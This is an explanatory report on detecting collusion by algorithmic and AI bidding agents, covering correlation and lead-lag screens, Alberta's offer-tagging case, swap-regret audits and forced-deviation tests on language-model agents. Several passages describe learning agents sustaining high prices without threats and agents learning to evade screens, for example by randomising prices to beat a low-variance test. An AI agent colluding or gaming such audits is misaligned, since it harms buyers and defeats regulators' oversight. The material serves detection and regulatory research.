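An investigator with individual bids can test whether two agents' bids move together, but the result can depend on whether the test uses the level of the bids or their daily changes. Suppose two gas plants each raise their bids by €2 for every €1 rise in the gas price, and also make independent random daily adjustments with a standard deviation of €5. If the gas price has a standard deviation of €10 over the year but typically moves by only 50 cents from one day to the next, the correlation between the two plants' bids will be 0.94 in levels and about 0.02 in daily changes.

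Correlating changes in bids is therefore safer when costs drift, but it misses some collusion. If two agents both hold their bids at €140 all month, there are no changes to correlate.

*Partial correlation* removes a common cause that the investigator can measure. The investigator predicts each agent's bid from the common cause, subtracts the prediction, and correlates what is left. For agents A and B and a forecast F, the result is

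(r_AB − r_AF × r_BF) / √((1 − r_AF²) × (1 − r_BF²))

where each r is an ordinary correlation. If both agents' bids have a correlation of 0.9 with the forecast, the forecast alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, between them. An observed correlation of 0.81 therefore leaves nothing to explain. If the observed correlation is 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47.

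The partial correlation of 0.47 might reflect coordination, but another shared input could also produce it. Suppose both agents receive outage alerts from the same data company. If the alerts account for 47 per cent of the variation that the forecast leaves unexplained in each bid, and push both bids the same way, they will produce this correlation without either agent responding to the other. This is herding, and an investigator who does not know about the alerts cannot rule it out with any amount of bid data.

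Measuring the right input inaccurately has a similar effect. Suppose the correlation between two agents' bids is 0.81 and comes entirely from a forecast that both firms bought. The investigator has only the grid operator's public forecast, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the one they bought. Each agent's bids then have a correlation of 0.81 with the public forecast, and controlling for that forecast leaves a correlation of about 0.45 between the bids. That is almost the same as in the suspicious case, even though the forecast the firms bought explains all of the original correlation.

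Controlling for too many variables can hide coordination. The simulated traders in Dou and colleagues' study punished each other by reacting to the last market price, so controlling for that price would remove the link between them. Controlling for a shared optimiser's recommendations would do the same if the optimiser is the hub. It is sensible to run the test with and without such variables and explain any difference.

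A small correlation can also look more certain than it is. With 8,760 independent hours in a year, a correlation above about 0.02 would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the agents reconsider their bids only once a day, there are only 365 independent observations and the threshold rises to about 0.10.

### Who reacts to whom

A lead-lag test asks whether one agent's past moves help predict another's next move. A typical version estimates

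A's change now = b₁ × (B's change one round ago) + b₂ × (B's change two rounds ago) + … + A's own past changes + common causes + error

and tests whether the b coefficients are zero. The main weakness is that two agents may react to the same news at different speeds. If B updates its bids every five minutes and A every hour, A will appear to follow B even if it has never seen B's bids.

The timing of published data can help distinguish coordination from a common shock, because an agent cannot react to another's bid before seeing it. In the Campania case, the firms seem to have communicated through public data that the operator released with a delay. Their bids in a given week were related to bids from two weeks earlier rather than the previous week. A common shock would be unlikely to produce that lag.

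An agent can react to its rival without colluding. An agent that undercuts its rival after every bid also produces a strong lead-lag relationship, but its customers benefit. The investigator therefore has to check whether the reaction raises or lowers prices.

### Alberta's anonymous offers

The most thorough public attempt to apply these ideas to a power market comes from Alberta, which holds an auction every hour. Until May 2017, the market operator published every offer, without names, about ten minutes after the hour ended, and released the names after 60 days. In a report for the province's market monitor, CRA (2011) warned that this publication and two others might let firms infer their rivals' offers in close to real time, with some noise.

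In August 2013 the monitor alleged that large generators were doing this, "tagging" their offers with recognisable patterns. A rival could then see who was holding capacity at a high price, and raise its own offers without fear that the first firm would undercut it. The monitor gave ten days as examples but did not describe the patterns.

Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, obtained the offers with the names attached and found two pricing patterns. In one, the generator TransCanada's prices on the first day of the month ended in 6 cents, or in 6 cents plus a multiple of 9, such as 15 or 24. On the second day the same rule applied from 7 cents, and the cycle restarted from 6 cents on the 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th. Between January 2011 and June 2013, 86.5 per cent of the company's offers above $100 per megawatt-hour (MWh) fitted this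 pattern. Its rival ATCO could have attributed every offer above $100 that fitted the pattern to TransCanada and been right 87 per cent of the time. The pattern ended in August 2013, the month of the monitor's report.

Capital Power sometimes made a series of at least four offers at whole-dollar prices exactly $1 apart. Peak prices were 6 per cent higher on average in the hours when it did so, but it also tended to do this on high-demand days. Three of its four large rivals would have been right only about a third of the time if they had used the pattern to identify Capital Power's offers, because many of ATCO's offers fitted it too.

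Brown and colleagues used the timetable to test whether firms acted on the published offers. Offers for 5 to 6 am appeared at 6:10, and firms had to change their prices at least two hours ahead. The first full hour they could change was therefore 9 to 10 am, four hours after the hour those offers covered.

The study recorded a move when a firm's rivals together changed the quantity they offered at prices above $100 by more than 100 MWh, and a reaction when the firm changed its own by more than 10 MWh. It excluded changes that were already in the previous day's offers. It controlled for surprises in demand and wind, import capacity, the time, and the firm's own behaviour over the past 24 hours.

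The most common delay was one hour for all five large firms. That is too soon for a reaction to the published offers, so Brown and colleagues attribute it to shocks that affected several firms at once. ATCO and Capital Power had a second peak at four hours. With the controls in place, a move by rivals four hours earlier raised ATCO's chance of reacting by 2.5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 12.1 per cent. It raised Capital Power's by 2.2 points, compared with an average of 6.2 per cent. TransCanada showed no clear reaction at four hours.

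This is good evidence that two firms read the published offers, but a firm acting alone would have read them too. Brown, Eckert and Silveira (2025), in *Wholesale Price Prediction*, study whether the same data can help forecast prices, which is useful to any seller.

Software can recognise firms from their offers even without an obvious pattern. Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues (2023), in *Information and Transparency*, used a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. They trained it on three months of named offers and tested it on a later month, leaving a gap for the 60-day delay. Before August 2013, it chose correctly among the large rivals under suspicion and "other" 86 per cent of the time on average. If ATCO had always guessed "other", it would have been right for 63 per cent of offers in May 2013.

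After the monitor's report, TransCanada's price endings became much more random. Of the offers the learning program labelled as TransCanada's, over 80 per cent were correctly labelled in July but under 50 per cent in September. Accuracy recovered by November, once the training data included the new behaviour. In the months before the report, the most useful clue was the size of each block of power, which may simply reflect the size of the plant. The cents in the price, which have no obvious economic purpose, also helped. The experiment shows that removing names gives little protection against a rival with a competent learning program, but it does not test whether anyone coordinated.

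In *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, Brown and Eckert (2019) tested whether the firms' offers made sense for a firm acting alone. TransCanada and Capital Power could both have expected to earn more by changing their offers if their rivals' offers had stayed the same. For Capital Power, the forgone profit was as much as 18.5 per cent of its average hourly expected profit in the hours when it used its pattern. ATCO's offers were consistent with maximising its own profit, although it reacted to its rivals. TransCanada did not clearly react at four hours. The test for reactions to rivals and the test of self-interest therefore flagged different pairs of firms.

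Industry participants told Brown and Eckert that the patterns might have innocent explanations. A trader may want to spot the company's own offers quickly in public data, or may just be bored. These motives could explain the odd cents, but not the forgone profit.

In 2017 the Alberta Utilities Commission ordered an end to the publication. It found that the data had helped firms exercise market power in certain conditions, and that firms could use the data for signalling. It did not find that the data had facilitated coordination in any specific instance, but the evidence at the hearing included no analysis of the tagging patterns, so the lack of such a finding is limited support for the firms.

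### Dependence that correlation misses

Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so it can miss some punishments. Dou and colleagues' traders became more aggressive after an unusually large price move in either direction. Suppose the price surprise is −1, 0 or +1, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the next order is large after −1 or +1 and small after 0. The correlation between the surprise and the order size is zero, even though the surprise completely determines the order size.

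*Mutual information* picks this up. For two agents' choices a and b, it is the sum over all combinations of

p(a, b) × log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

where p is how often each choice or combination occurs. It is zero if the two are independent. In the example, with the surprise in place of one agent's choice, it is 1 bit, the most that a choice between two order sizes can carry.

*Transfer entropy* is the equivalent of a lead-lag test. To measure the influence of B on A, the investigator adds up

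p(a′, a, b) × log₂ [p(a′ | a, b) / p(a′ | a)]

where a and b are the agents' last choices and a′ is A's next one. The sum is zero if B's last choice does not improve a prediction that already uses A's own.

These measures need a lot of data. If two independent agents each choose among ten prices, their estimated mutual information over 500 rounds will average about 0.12 bits by chance. Transfer entropy is harder to estimate because it involves counting 1,000 combinations instead of 100. A common remedy is to shuffle the order of one agent's days, recalculate the measure many times, and check whether the real figure is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones. The shuffling should swap only similar days, such as windy weekdays, or it will remove the effects of common causes along with any coordination.

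The investigator can also calculate either measure separately for each level of a shared forecast. Like partial correlation, this accounts for the forecast but not for inputs nobody has measured. There is little evidence on how well such measures work on real power bids, and Brown and colleagues do not list them in their table of potential electricity screens.

### Breaks in behaviour

If collusion starts on a particular day, an agent's bids may change abruptly that day. An investigator can look for the change with a *cumulative sum*, a running total of each day's bid minus the average bid. Suppose an agent bids €40, €42, €41, €39 and €43, then €60, €61, €59, €62 and €58. The average is €50.50. The running total falls to −€47.50 on the fifth day and then climbs back to zero, so the break comes after day five.

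To see whether chance could explain this, the investigator repeatedly shuffles the ten bids and measures the range of the running total each time. Only about 4 per cent of all possible orders have a range of at least 47.5, so the confidence in the break is about 96 per cent.

*Detection of Collusive Behavior in Energy Markets* (Mihailescu, Vasirani and Ossowski, 2012) uses this as the first stage of a method for finding colluding groups. The second stage takes the agents that had a break and correlates the bids of every pair. If a pair's correlation exceeds a threshold, the two agents form a group or join one that already contains either of them.

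They applied the method to real bids from 60 participants in the Philippine electricity market on the island of Luzon in January 2012. Using 1,000 shuffles per test and a 95 per cent confidence threshold, they found 16 breaks among ten participants. The second stage put five of the ten in a single group.

The result for the five participants is hard to interpret because there was no known cartel to check it against, and Mihailescu and colleagues stress that such an analysis can only raise suspicion. The published break dates also give limited support to a joint plan. Only two of the five had a break on the same day, the 24th, although four had one between the 22nd and the 26th. A participant needs a strong correlation with only one member to join a group, so two members of the same group may have little in common.

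The method does not control for fuel costs, weather or demand. Mihailescu and colleagues planned to add each plant's type and location to help separate out the effect of weather. Shuffling assumes that each day's bid is independent of the day before. An agent that raised its bid by the same small amount every day for a month, in line with the gas price, would show a break with more than 99 per cent confidence, even though its behaviour never changed. With 60 participants and a 95 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce some breaks. The study shows the calculation is practical with freely available data, but not that it finds cartels.

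### Petrol stations that started using algorithms

Breaks in behaviour can also reveal when a firm began using a pricing algorithm. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, point out that information about firms' pricing software is rarely available. German petrol stations gained wide access to such software in 2017, but there was no list of the stations that bought it, so the researchers looked for breaks associated with algorithmic pricing. For example, a station with new software might start to change its price more often and follow its rivals more quickly.

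Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that most breaks occurred around the time the software became widespread, which supports this reading. They then compared margins before and after adoption.

Comparing stations with and without the software would be misleading, because stations might buy it when they expect better business anyway. The study therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station. A national decision affects whether a station gets the software but has much less to do with local conditions. The approach would still go wrong if headquarters made other changes at the same time, such as signing a new supply contract that lowered costs.

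Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues reported that where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if one adopted algorithmic pricing, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. This pattern makes cheaper fuel or better demand forecasts a less likely explanation, because either should also have helped a station that had no competitors or adopted alone.

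Of the three applications, this one provides the strongest real-world evidence, because it includes comparison groups and a prediction that could have failed. But it doesn't identify the mechanism. The programs may have learned to respond to each other, or the software supplier may have acted as a hub. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two of the same researchers, also raises the possibility of a hub.

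The same design could work for electricity, since a firm that installs an automatic bidder will probably revise its offers more often. From October 2027, algorithm codes in EU trade reports should remove the need to guess when a firm began using one for standard electricity contracts.

### Classifiers and clusters

A trained classifier combines several screens. Researchers take markets where courts or regulators have established when a cartel operated, calculate screens such as the coefficient of variation for each period, and train the classifier to tell the cartel periods from the others. They then test it on cases that were not in the training data.

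Proz and Huber (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, applied machine learning to real data from two Italian electricity cartels, using measures of how offer prices were distributed. Their results are more relevant here than those from construction or petrol, but they cover only two cases, and both cartels were agreements between companies rather than between AI agents. Classifiers trained on cases from one country also do not always work well on cases from another. When researchers trained classifiers on Swiss bid-rigging cases and tested them on Japanese ones, or the reverse, success depended on the algorithm.

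Most power markets have no proven cartel on which to train a classifier. One study of Brazilian road maintenance auctions avoided the need for one by sorting the auctions into clusters and training a classifier on the cluster labels. But the clusters may reflect something other than collusion. In a hydroelectric market, for example, they might separate wet seasons from dry ones, and the classifier would then detect the season instead of collusion.

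Clustering can also group the agents themselves. The investigator links any two agents whose partial correlation exceeds a threshold, then looks for groups with many internal links and few links to outsiders. In share trading, researchers have used similar methods to find groups of traders who buy and sell mostly among themselves to push up a price. Mihailescu and colleagues note that this trading pattern cannot serve as a marker in energy markets. Bidders in a power auction sell to a common pool, so the links must come from similar behaviour, and plants with the same fuel or software supplier will tend to cluster too.

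### Screens for learning agents

Research on screens for learning agents is at an early stage and has mostly used simulated data. *Review of Market Power Detection in Distribution Networks* surveys methods for local electricity markets and simulates reinforcement-learning agents, but its subject is market power rather than coordination as such. Idowu and colleagues propose adapting statistical screens and other anti-cartel tools to AI agents, but they do not test a new screen.

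One reported experiment built a simple screen into training. Q-learning agents set prices for competing platforms in a simulated market and received a penalty whenever their price exceeded the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. But the rule may be easy to get round. If the average covers only the agents' current prices, two agents that raise their prices to the same level will never exceed it.

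Screens built for human cartels may well miss some learning agents. A human cartel may hold one price for months because renegotiating it is risky, but a program can revise its bids every five minutes and still keep them high on average. A lead-lag test would not detect the agents in Dou and colleagues' noisy market, because they earned high profits without reacting to each other.

Agents could also learn to avoid a screen. If a firm trained its agent with a penalty for triggering the low-variance test, the agent could vary its price randomly between €60 and €80 while keeping the average at €70. Brown and colleagues therefore prefer screens that firms cannot beat without substantial extra cost. A test for retaliation meets this standard better than a test for steady prices. Agents that rely on the threat of punishment can disguise or delay their reactions, but if they stop reacting altogether,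 undercutting becomes profitable again.

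## Testing each agent's bids against its own interest

A competing firm has no reason to keep turning down profit it could earn on its own. An auditor can therefore test each agent separately by calculating how much more it would have earned with different bids. In the earlier example, firm C bid €71 against B's €70 and sold nothing. Its running cost was €50, so a bid of €69 would have earned it €5,700 an hour. If C does this for 100 hours under the same conditions, it gives up €570,000.

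### Two kinds of regret

That €570,000 is C's total regret against a fixed bid. The auditor looks for the single bid that would have earned the most if C had used it in every round, and compares that profit with what C actually earned. Averaged over T rounds, this is *external regret*:

external regret = max over p of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the agent's actual bid in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit a bid of p would have earned in that round if the rivals' bids had stayed the same. C's external regret is €5,700 an hour.

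External regret can miss an agent that holds back only some of the time. Suppose B bids €70 in 50 of the 100 hours, and C again bids €71. In the other 50 hours B's plant is under repair, and C sells 300 MW at the market's price cap of €150. C earns €1.5 million in total. A fixed bid of €69 would have earned €570,000, and a fixed bid of €150 would have earned the same €1.5 million, so C's external regret is zero. Yet C could have earned €285,000 more by bidding €69 whenever it bid €71 and keeping its other bids the same.

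*Swap regret*, also called *calibrated regret*, counts that gain:

swap regret = (1/T) × Σ over p of { max over q of Σ over rounds with bid p of [uₜ(q) − uₜ(p)] }

For each bid p the agent used, the auditor finds the single bid q that would have earned the most across all the rounds in which the agent bid p, then adds up the gains over every p. An agent that bids €71 in some hours and €150 in others can evidently tell those hours apart, and a competing firm would use that knowledge to choose the most profitable bid for each group of hours.

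Both measures hold the rivals' bids fixed. C's owner might object that undercutting B would have started a price war. *Policy regret* accounts for this by comparing the agent's profit with what it would have earned by bidding differently if its rivals had reacted to the change. If B would have retaliated for long enough, C's policy regret is zero. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) see algorithms that minimise policy regret as a problem for pricing, because they can settle on prices that are not a best response in any single round. In an audit based on swap regret, the fear of a price war is deliberately not accepted as a defence, because fear of retaliation sustains collusive prices.

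### The audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose that regulators require every seller's pricing algorithm to show low swap regret. They assume that a seller is not colluding if its prices are close to the best response to its market. If every seller's swap regret shrinks towards zero, their prices approach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no seller can gain by replacing any price it uses, given what that price reveals about market conditions. Prices can still move together in such an equilibrium, as when hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays.

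From each round, the regulator needs the price, the quantity sold, and the probabilities with which the algorithm chose among its possible prices. It does not need the algorithm's code or the rivals' prices. The probabilities let the regulator estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. For each possible price, the regulator divides the quantity sold by the probability of choosing that price in rounds when the seller used it, records zero in all other rounds, and averages the results. If C bids €69 at random in 5 per cent of hours and sells 300 MW each time, each of those hours counts as 6,000 MW, and the average over all hours is 300 MW, which is the quantity C sells at €69.

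This works only if the agent occasionally tries every price. Most good algorithms can do this by choosing a price at random in a small share of rounds, though each experiment may cost the firm some profit.

The audit assumes that each unit costs the seller the same in every round, but the regulator needs to know only a range for that cost. The audit calculates the regret at every cost in the range and uses the lowest. If C's cost is between €40 and €60, the lowest regret is €2,700 an hour, at a cost of €60. If the range extended to €69, C would pass.

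Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that whether a seller passes can depend on what the regulator knows about its costs. They simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, whose prices usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable correlated equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator thought 0.3 was possible. The researchers recommend investigating costs further in such cases, and suggest that outside software suppliers could be required to log the costs their clients enter.

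The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

T ≥ 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, P the highest of them, r the permitted regret, α the chance of error and π the lowest probability with which the agent uses any price. Take ten prices, a permitted regret of 5 per cent of the highest price, a 5 per cent chance of error, and an agent that uses each price at least 2 per cent of the time. The formula gives about 1.7 billion rounds, or 16,000 years of five-minute auctions. This is a worst-case bound, so a real test might need far less data, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

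With enough data, a seller that experiments enough and whose true regret is at most r will pass with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will fail with the same probability. There is no guarantee between those levels. A pass applies only to the period in the records. For example, a firm that tossed a coin to choose between a colluding program and a competing one would pass if it ended up running the competing one.

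The 2025 paper also removes the requirement that an agent try every price. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest sales that fit the records, which are the agent's sales at the next-lower price it did use, or full sales if it never used a lower one. This puts the burden of proof on the firm. Suppose C bids its cost of €50 and B always bids €49 and sells 300 MW, which is the best B can do alone. An auditor who cannot see C's bids has to assume that B could have sold 300 MW at €150, so B fails the audit because it never tried a higher price.

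*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) argues for requiring low swap regret, on the grounds that such a rule would protect trade secrets and leave firms free to develop new algorithms.

### Screens for procurement auctions

The auditor of a sealed-bid auction can often see every bid and then calculate what a different bid would have won. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) used this calculation to test for competition in Japan. They noticed that there were usually few losing bids just above the winning bid.

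Suppose a contractor with a cost of 90 regularly wins with bids of 100. Raising its bids by 1 per cent would increase its profit on each contract from 10 to 11, so the increase would pay unless it lost more than one in eleven of the contracts it now wins. If rivals almost never bid between 100 and 101, the contractor is giving up profit it could easily earn. Like C, it has regret, though its bids are too low rather than too high. A gap just above the winning bid makes sense in a cartel, because the chosen winner needs a safe margin. Chassang and colleagues show that extreme forms of this pattern are inconsistent with competition, whatever the firms know about one another.

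| | Hartline audit | Chassang screens |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One seller's prices, sales and choice probabilities | Every bidder's bids |
| Sales at other prices | Estimated from the seller's own experiments | Calculated from the auction's rules |
| Seller's cost | The same every round, within a range | Can differ between auctions |
| Alternatives considered | Any replacement for each price | The same percentage change to all bids |

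Firms can learn to pass such tests. Kawai and Nakabayashi, two of the same researchers, followed a group of firms after an intervention and compared them with a control group. The firms changed their bidding, and a test for bid-rigging no longer rejected the hypothesis that they were competing. The evidence suggests that the firms kept colluding and hid it.

### Honest agents that fail

An agent can also have high regret because it is badly built. If someone had entered C's running cost as €71 instead of €50, its agent might have bid €71 for 100 hours and given up the same €570,000. Hartline and colleagues concede that such a firm would fail the test. They don't think this matters much, because firms use pricing algorithms to make money and have no sound business reason to keep a bad one when good ones are easy to obtain.

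This is a reasonable argument for a rule about which algorithms firms may use, but a much weaker one for concluding that a firm which fails the test has coordinated with anyone. An agent will also have regret while it is still learning, or relearning after a sudden change in the market. The speculators in Dou and colleagues' noisy market would probably fail too, because they had wrongly given up on large orders, but they did not react to each other.

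A looser threshold would flag fewer honest agents. But Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that when honest bids are noisy, a threshold loose enough to pass them can also pass some coordinated bids.

### High prices without threats

The most serious challenge to the idea that low regret shows competition comes from Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) brought the result to a wider audience. In their simplest market, two sellers offer the same product and have no costs. The buyer always buys one unit and takes the cheaper offer. If prices run from 1 cent to $1 in steps of a cent, neither seller charges more than 2 cents in a single-round Nash equilibrium. Prices can nevertheless rise far above that level:

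1. The first seller uses a learning algorithm with low swap regret.
2. The second seller draws a price at random between 1 cent and $1 in every round, and ignores everything the first seller does.
3. The learner discovers which prices pay. At a price of p dollars, it is cheaper than its rival in a share 1 − p of rounds, so it earns about p × (1 − p). That is 9 cents a round at a price of 10 cents and 25 cents at a price of 50 cents, which is the best it can do. It therefore settles at about 50 cents.
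4. The second seller now wins whenever its random price is below 50 cents. It earns an average of 12.5 cents a round, and the buyer pays an average of 37.5 cents.

The second seller never reacts, so it cannot be threatening anyone. The learner is not making a mistake either, because its rival's frequent high prices make it unprofitable to charge only a few cents.

The second seller can do better by choosing its random prices more carefully. If prices can take any value, it can set the chance of its price being above p to v/p, for every p between v and $1. The learner then earns v at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment makes a price just below $1 the learner's best choice. The second seller earns v × ln(1/v), which is highest when v is 1/e, or about 37 cents. Each seller then earns that amount per round, and the buyer pays about 74 cents on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues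 found nearly the same values numerically for markets with up to 200 price levels.

Neither seller can gain much by switching to another algorithm. The learner already responds almost perfectly to its rival's fixed odds. Against a learner with low swap regret, no strategy, however reactive, does noticeably better in the long run than the best fixed odds. The two algorithms are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, although the prices are not an equilibrium of a single round.

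Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if the first seller uses any algorithm with low external regret and the second earns at least as much as it would from random pricing, both get a fixed share of the monopoly revenue, however finely the price range is divided. The proof guarantees only a very small share, about 1 per cent for the second seller, so the evidence for near-monopoly prices comes from the numerical results. The result also holds when customers switch gradually to the cheaper seller, provided they are sensitive enough to price.

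Many economists define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments, and a test for retaliation would find none in this example. The example depends on one seller continuing to pick prices at random with the same probabilities while the other learns. A real firm might abandon random pricing before its rival had finished learning, particularly if it was losing sales every day.

### What auditors reply

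In this example, the first seller passes the audit while the buyer pays many times the competitive price. Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would fail it. When the first seller charges 50 cents, the second could have won every round at a fixed price of 49 cents, earning 49 cents a round instead of 12.5, so its regret is 36.5 cents a round. They add that two sellers cannot both have vanishing swap regret while keeping prices above the level of a correlated equilibrium. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that low swap regret has to hold for both sellers.

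The reply is correct, but it means that an audit finding low regret at one firm is almost no evidence of whether its market is competitive. A regulator has to audit every seller large enough to affect the price, including those that use a simple price list or no software at all. If the rule covered only learning algorithms, the seller responsible for the high prices in this example would be exempt.

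The second seller could also argue that its 36.5 cents of regret isn't real, because the learner would soon undercut a fixed price of 49 cents. The audit ignores this, as it does C's fear of a price war. In effect, it forbids firms from profiting by steering a rival's algorithm, even if they make no threats.

Auditing every seller for external regret would not be enough. Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct a market in which both sellers have vanishing external regret, yet both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium. One seller uses a common type of learning algorithm that favours whichever price would have earned the most so far, and the other seller exploits it. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' simplest market, however, prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use this type of algorithm.

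Agents that pass the audit may still respond to one another. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are games in which agents with low swap regret inevitably generate information that is valuable to them. The paper concludes that laws against all implicit information exchange between algorithms could rule out algorithms that compete well. The proof uses specially constructed games, so it doesn't show that this happens in every market, but it is another reason not to treat correlated bids as proof of collusion.

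### Whole bid curves in electricity

In electricity auctions, the market operator has every offer and can rerun the auction with one offer changed. This removes the audit's largest practical problem, because an agent doesn't need to experiment and the auditor doesn't need billions of rounds. Brown and Eckert used this kind of calculation to estimate the profit that two Alberta generators gave up.

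Costs are also easier to estimate than in most markets, although they change with fuel and carbon prices. If the auditor allows for a constant error of up to €10 either way in the cost estimate, C's regret over the 100 hours is at least €270,000. The €12,600 start-up cost mentioned earlier barely matters if the 100 hours are consecutive. If they come as 50 separate two-hour periods, the starts would cost more than the €570,000, and C was right to stay out.

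The harder problem is that a generator submits a whole curve of prices and quantities. With ten price bands and 20 possible prices for each, a firm can set its prices in about 20 million ways without the price falling from one band to the next, even before it chooses how much to put in each band. An auditor can test only simple changes, such as lowering every price by 5 per cent or moving some output to a cheaper band. The regret is real if one of these changes would have raised profit, but even if none would, a more complicated change might have.

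Even C's €570,000 is too low if C can offer different parts of its output at different prices. It could have offered 299 MW at €69 and the rest at €71. B would then have supplied the last megawatt and set the price at €70, and C would have earned €5,980 an hour instead of €5,700.

Curves also rarely repeat exactly, which can give an honest agent high swap regret. Suppose B randomly bids €60 in half of the hours and €70 in the other half, and C cannot predict which. Bidding €69 every time earns C an average of €2,850 an hour, compared with €2,700 for bidding €59. If C always bids €69, its swap regret is zero. But if its bids differ by a fraction of a cent each hour, no bid occurs twice, and swap regret compares each one with the best bid for that hour. C's regret would then be €1,350 an hour, only because it could not predict B's bids. The auditor therefore has to group similar curves, and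 the result depends partly on how broad the groups are.

Low regret is also weaker evidence against coordination when supply is tight. If demand rises from 800 to 1,000 MW, the wind farms' 500 MW and B's 400 MW cannot meet it. B can bid its cost of €30 while C bids the cap of €150, sells the last 100 MW and sets the price. Neither firm could do better by changing only its own bid, so both have zero regret. If both bid at cost, the price would be €50. Regret is also zero for both if C bids at cost and B sets the price at the cap. Two agents that took turns setting the price would therefore pass the audit every hour, whether or not they had coordinated the turns.

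## Testing agents by forcing a deviation

An auditor who can run copies of the agents can force one of them to undercut the others and watch how they react. Calvano and colleagues did this with their pricing programs, and later studies have refined the method. The test is useful because a regret calculation can show that an agent passed up profit, but not how its rivals would have reacted if the agent had taken that profit. Market records rarely show those reactions either, because agents that coordinate successfully hardly ever undercut one another.

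### The procedure

Suppose an auditor has copies of the two agents that bid for the gas and oil plants in the earlier example. Both offer at $140 and split the last 50 MW, and the gas plant earns $2,250 an hour. The test has five steps:

1. Load both agents into a simulated auction as they stood in the market, with their learned weights or tables and their memory of recent rounds. A language-model agent also needs its prompt and notes.
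2. Switch off learning and let the agents bid until prices settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) allows 50 rounds for this.
3. Save the state of the simulation and make two copies of it.
4. In one copy, replace the gas agent's next offer with $139. Leave the other copy alone as the control.
5. Let both agents bid normally again and compare the two copies round by round.

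Suppose the oil agent reacts by offering at its cost of $80 for three rounds while the gas agent offers $79, and both then return to $140.

| Round | Gas plant's profit in the control | Gas plant's profit after undercutting | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undercut) | $2,250 | $4,450 | $2,200 |
| 2 | $2,250 | $1,450 | $1,400 |
| 3 | $2,250 | $1,450 | $600 |
| 4 | $2,250 | $1,450 | −$200 |
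| 5 | $2,250 | $2,250 | −$200 |

The undercut leaves the gas plant $200 worse off, but an auditor who stopped after round 3 would have concluded that undercutting was profitable. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) follows the agents for four to eight rounds after the deviation. It is safer to continue until the prices in the two copies have matched for several rounds, because nobody knows beforehand how long a punishment will last. In simulations where demand varied, *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found that agents charged low prices regardless of demand for several rounds after a deviation, then quickly returned to high ones.

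Demand, wind, fuel costs, outages and every random draw have to be the same in both copies, so that any difference comes from the forced offer. This is harder with language models, whose output is partly random and who may bid differently in two identical situations. Tran and Yu gave each call to the model the same random seed in both copies. They also ran the test without a forced deviation to measure how much the copies would still differ. Rivals' orders matched in 94 to 98 per cent of calls to models on the researchers' own server, but in only 23 to 45 per cent of calls to models on OpenAI's service, which does not guarantee that a seed will reproduce an answer. The mismatch adds noise without biasing the result, so the auditor needs more runs.

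The auditor should also repeat the test from different starting points and with undercuts of different sizes. Some agents may ignore a $1 cut but retaliate against a $20 one.

### Telling punishment from competition

A rival that cuts its price after an undercut may just be competing. If the gas agent offers at $139, the oil agent's most profitable reply is about $138, which wins back all of the sales. An offer of $138 is therefore not evidence of punishment, but an offer of $80 is, because the oil agent gives up profit by making it.

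The auditor therefore has to compare the rival's response with what a firm that cared only about the current round would have done. Tran and Yu calculate that, in the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues used, such a firm would match 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's price cut. If both firms charge 1.81 and one cuts to 1.63, the other would cut to between 1.73 and 1.76 under ordinary competition. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) counts any price cut by the rival within five rounds as support for collusion, but a competing firm could easily meet that standard.

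Tran and Yu's main experiment shows why the test is worth running. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices, some against a rival that always copied the agent's last price and others against a rival that often undercut. They then paired each agent with a copy of itself. For the first agent trained of each kind, the pair charged twice its cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so the two pairs could not be told apart by their prices or profits.

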